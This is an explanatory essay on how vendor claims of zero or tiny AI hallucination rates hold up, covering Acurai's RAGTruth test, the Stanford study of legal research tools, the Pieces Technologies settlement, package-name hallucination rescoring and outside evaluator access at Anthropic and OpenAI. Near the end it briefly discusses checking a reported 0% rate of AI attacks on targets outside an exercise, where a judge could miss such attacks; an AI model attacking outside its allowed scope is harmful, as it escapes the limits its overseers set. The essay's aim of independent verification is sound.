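Wood and Forbes had some reason to set aside RAGTruth's annotations, which describe the old answers and are known to be incomplete. Someone had to judge the new answers, but the two people who did so run the company that sells the method. Pairs of RAGTruth annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. At that rate, two people would disagree on about 3 of 37 answers, so another scorer might have found at least one hallucination.

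Acurai's press release mentions neither the 37 cases nor the interval. It describes RAGTruth as an independent benchmark. The dataset is independent, but the selection of cases and the scoring were not. Wood and Forbes first posted the work under an even broader title, *100% Hallucination Elimination Using Acurai*.

In a published peer review, Magee (2025) called that title misleading because the method addresses only faithfulness to supplied documents. By March 2025, the paper had the narrower title that names RAGTruth and the two models. Another reviewer, Anghelescu (2025), found the results convincing but asked for precise criteria for what counts as a hallucination and an explanation of how the authors resolved ambiguous cases.

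Neither reviewer describes running the test again. Wood and Forbes provide a link to their code for this purpose, but nobody appears to have published an independent rerun in the two years since. The work would be modest:

1. Two people with no connection to Acurai rescore the 37 answers, mixed with answers from the unmodified models so that they can't tell which are which.
2. They run the original and the rewritten prompts 20 times each, which produces 1,480 answers.
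3. They draw 300 prompts at random from the whole dataset, including those that the models originally handled correctly, and count every kind of hallucination.

The unmodified models would hallucinate on about 41 of those 300 prompts, according to RAGTruth's original labels. If Acurai produced no hallucinations on them, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1%. That would not establish that Acurai eliminates 100% of hallucinations, but it would be far better evidence than the 37 cases.

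### AINGENS's 0 of 75

AINGENS (2026), a company that sells writing software for the life sciences, reported zero hallucinations in 75 answers from its product MACg. MACg answered the same 15 questions about each of five published clinical papers, and one reviewer with a doctorate in pharmacy compared the answers with the papers.

AINGENS discloses much more than Acurai did in its press release. It gives the sample size, calls the test a pilot, and states that it used one system, one reviewer and no adversarial questions. It also plans larger tests with several independent reviewers.

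If the 75 answers were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3.9%. They probably aren't, since one confusing table could cause several errors. Treating each of the five papers as one observation gives a bound of 45%. Both bounds apply only if the papers are a random sample of those that customers upload, which AINGENS doesn't claim.

AINGENS also concludes that workflow design is a major cause of hallucinations. A test of a single system can't show this. AINGENS would have to give the same papers and questions to the same language model without the workflow. The model might also answer all 75 correctly.

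### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues carried out one of the most thorough outside tests of strong claims about hallucination. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool Lexis+ AI. Its competitor Thomson Reuters had said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Neither company had published evidence for its claims.

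The team wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before asking the tools any of them, with one exception. This prevented the team from keeping only the questions that made the tools fail. The questions covered general legal research, differences between courts, recent changes in the law, simple facts about cases, and false assumptions by the user.

People with legal training scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no sources for its main claims. Another person scored 48 of the answers without seeing the first scores and agreed on 85.4% of them.

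| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Thomson Reuters owns both Westlaw and Practical Law. Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was about as low as Lexis+ AI's, but mainly because the tool gave few complete answers.

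Whether the LexisNexis claim holds depends partly on how "hallucination-free" is defined. When Magesh and colleagues asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. The case exists and the link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in a narrow sense. LexisNexis later explained that it promised real linked citations, not perfection. Magesh and colleagues mention a report that the tool did not always meet even this standard, because in 2024 it had cited cases from 2025.

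Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, which had tested only Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that the company said this tool was not meant for research into primary law, such as statutes and court decisions. The objection was reasonable, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the right tool three times. It granted access after the first results appeared, and that tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

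Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed an accuracy of about 90% (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). This figure and the study's 42% may both be correct, because Thomson Reuters based its figure on how customers use the tool, whereas Magesh and colleagues chose challenging questions and did not count incomplete answers as accurate. But even at 90% accuracy, about one answer in ten is not accurate, so the company's figure gives little support to a claim that the tool avoids hallucinations.

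Thomson Reuters also changed its vocabulary. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (August 2024), Dahn, its head of Westlaw products, recommended the words "errors" or "inaccuracies" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. The broader terms make a claim easier to check because they also cover misread judgments, which cause problems for customers who rely on them even though the judgments exist.

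LexisNexis used the same study to advertise Lexis+ AI. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* reports that the tool was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. The comparison is correct, but the study also found that Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about one question in six.

These results describe products from the spring of 2024 and refute the broad claims that the companies made at the time. The rates are not estimates for any product that lawyers use in late 2026, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests.

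### Pieces Technologies and the Texas Attorney General

The hospital software company Pieces Technologies advertised less than one severe hallucination per 100,000. In 2024 the Texas Attorney General, rather than researchers, challenged the claim and called such figures "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

Pieces settled but told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, although Pieces can ask to end it after one. The settlement let Pieces explain its figure instead of hiring an auditor, so no outsider had to measure the rate.

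If the advertised rate of severe hallucinations is per summary, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries without one to support the claim with 95% confidence. Comparing each summary with the patient's record would have taken 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, which was more than enough for the test. If the advertised rate was right, up to 54 of them contained a severe hallucination.

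### Invented package names, scored twice

In April 2026, Churilov gave five newer models the prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had used to test 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In November, Churilov rescored the stored answers against the live registries, the public lists of software packages that programmers can install.

The earlier study found that invented names made up 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models on average and 21.7% for open ones. The five newer models ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, and the only open one was no worse than the rest. These results do not show whether the earlier figures were correct, because the models are different. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make their rates too low.

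The rescoring lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed, 189 came from correct code that used a real package under a different name, and 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model wrote the answer. Most of the others were not valid package names or could not be settled.

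Changes in the registries complicate rescoring. Between April and November, people registered 25 of the names that the models had invented. A simple search in November would have counted these as real packages. Churilov therefore compared the date of each package with the date of the answer, and counted a name as missing only if it was absent from two separate sources on two consecutive days.

Churilov wrote the rules before the first live check, which makes it harder to choose rules that give a preferred result. This protection is only partial, because Churilov kept the plan in a private record whose dates nobody else can confirm, and logged 20 later changes to it. Thirteen of these changes came before the first live check, and six more came before Churilov saw the results for the groups of names being compared.

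An author who rescores their own data is also not an independent judge. The corrections seem unlikely to be self-serving, though, because they made the models look better and the study's original finding less dramatic. Rerunning the old method did not reproduce the earlier list of 127 names that all five models invented, but gave 139 names instead. After the corrections, 104 remained.

Outsiders can check much of this work. Churilov has published the code and the summary results, and offers the raw answers to verified researchers on request. Earlier versions wrongly stated that the raw answers were already in a restricted archive.

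### What Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" measures

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. In late October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on which a model may abstain. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. A rate of 59% therefore means that Astra gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 59% of the questions it did not get right, not that 59% of all its answers were false.

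Two invented models show how misleading it would be to read this as an ordinary error rate:

| Result on 1,000 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 300 |
| Wrong | 59 | 77 |
| Abstained | 41 | 623 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 59% | 11% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 6.2% | 20.4% |

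Model A has a much higher "hallucination rate" than model B but gives fewer wrong answers. A user who wants the most reliable answers would prefer model A, but a developer who wants a model that recognises the limits of its knowledge might prefer model B.

A model could score zero on this measure by always abstaining, but none of these four scored zero. If the reference answers are right, the results refute any claim that these models never state a falsehood. They don't show how often the models would err on a shop's refund questions or a lawyer's research.

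### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Artificial Analysis can test released models, but many claims in launch documents rest on developers' internal tests. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside evaluators much closer access.

Anthropic announced in October that it would give six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

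In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

With this kind of access, an evaluator could in principle check a result such as OpenAI's 0% rate of attacks on targets outside an exercise by reading the raw runs, counting them, and looking for attacks that the judge missed. The agreed scope determines whether the evaluator may do this, and a delay could leave customers with the advertised zero long before they see the results of the check.

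In November, in its first assessment with this kind of close access, METR used internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. METR was free to criticise the company, and wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Readers of the public version therefore have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence.
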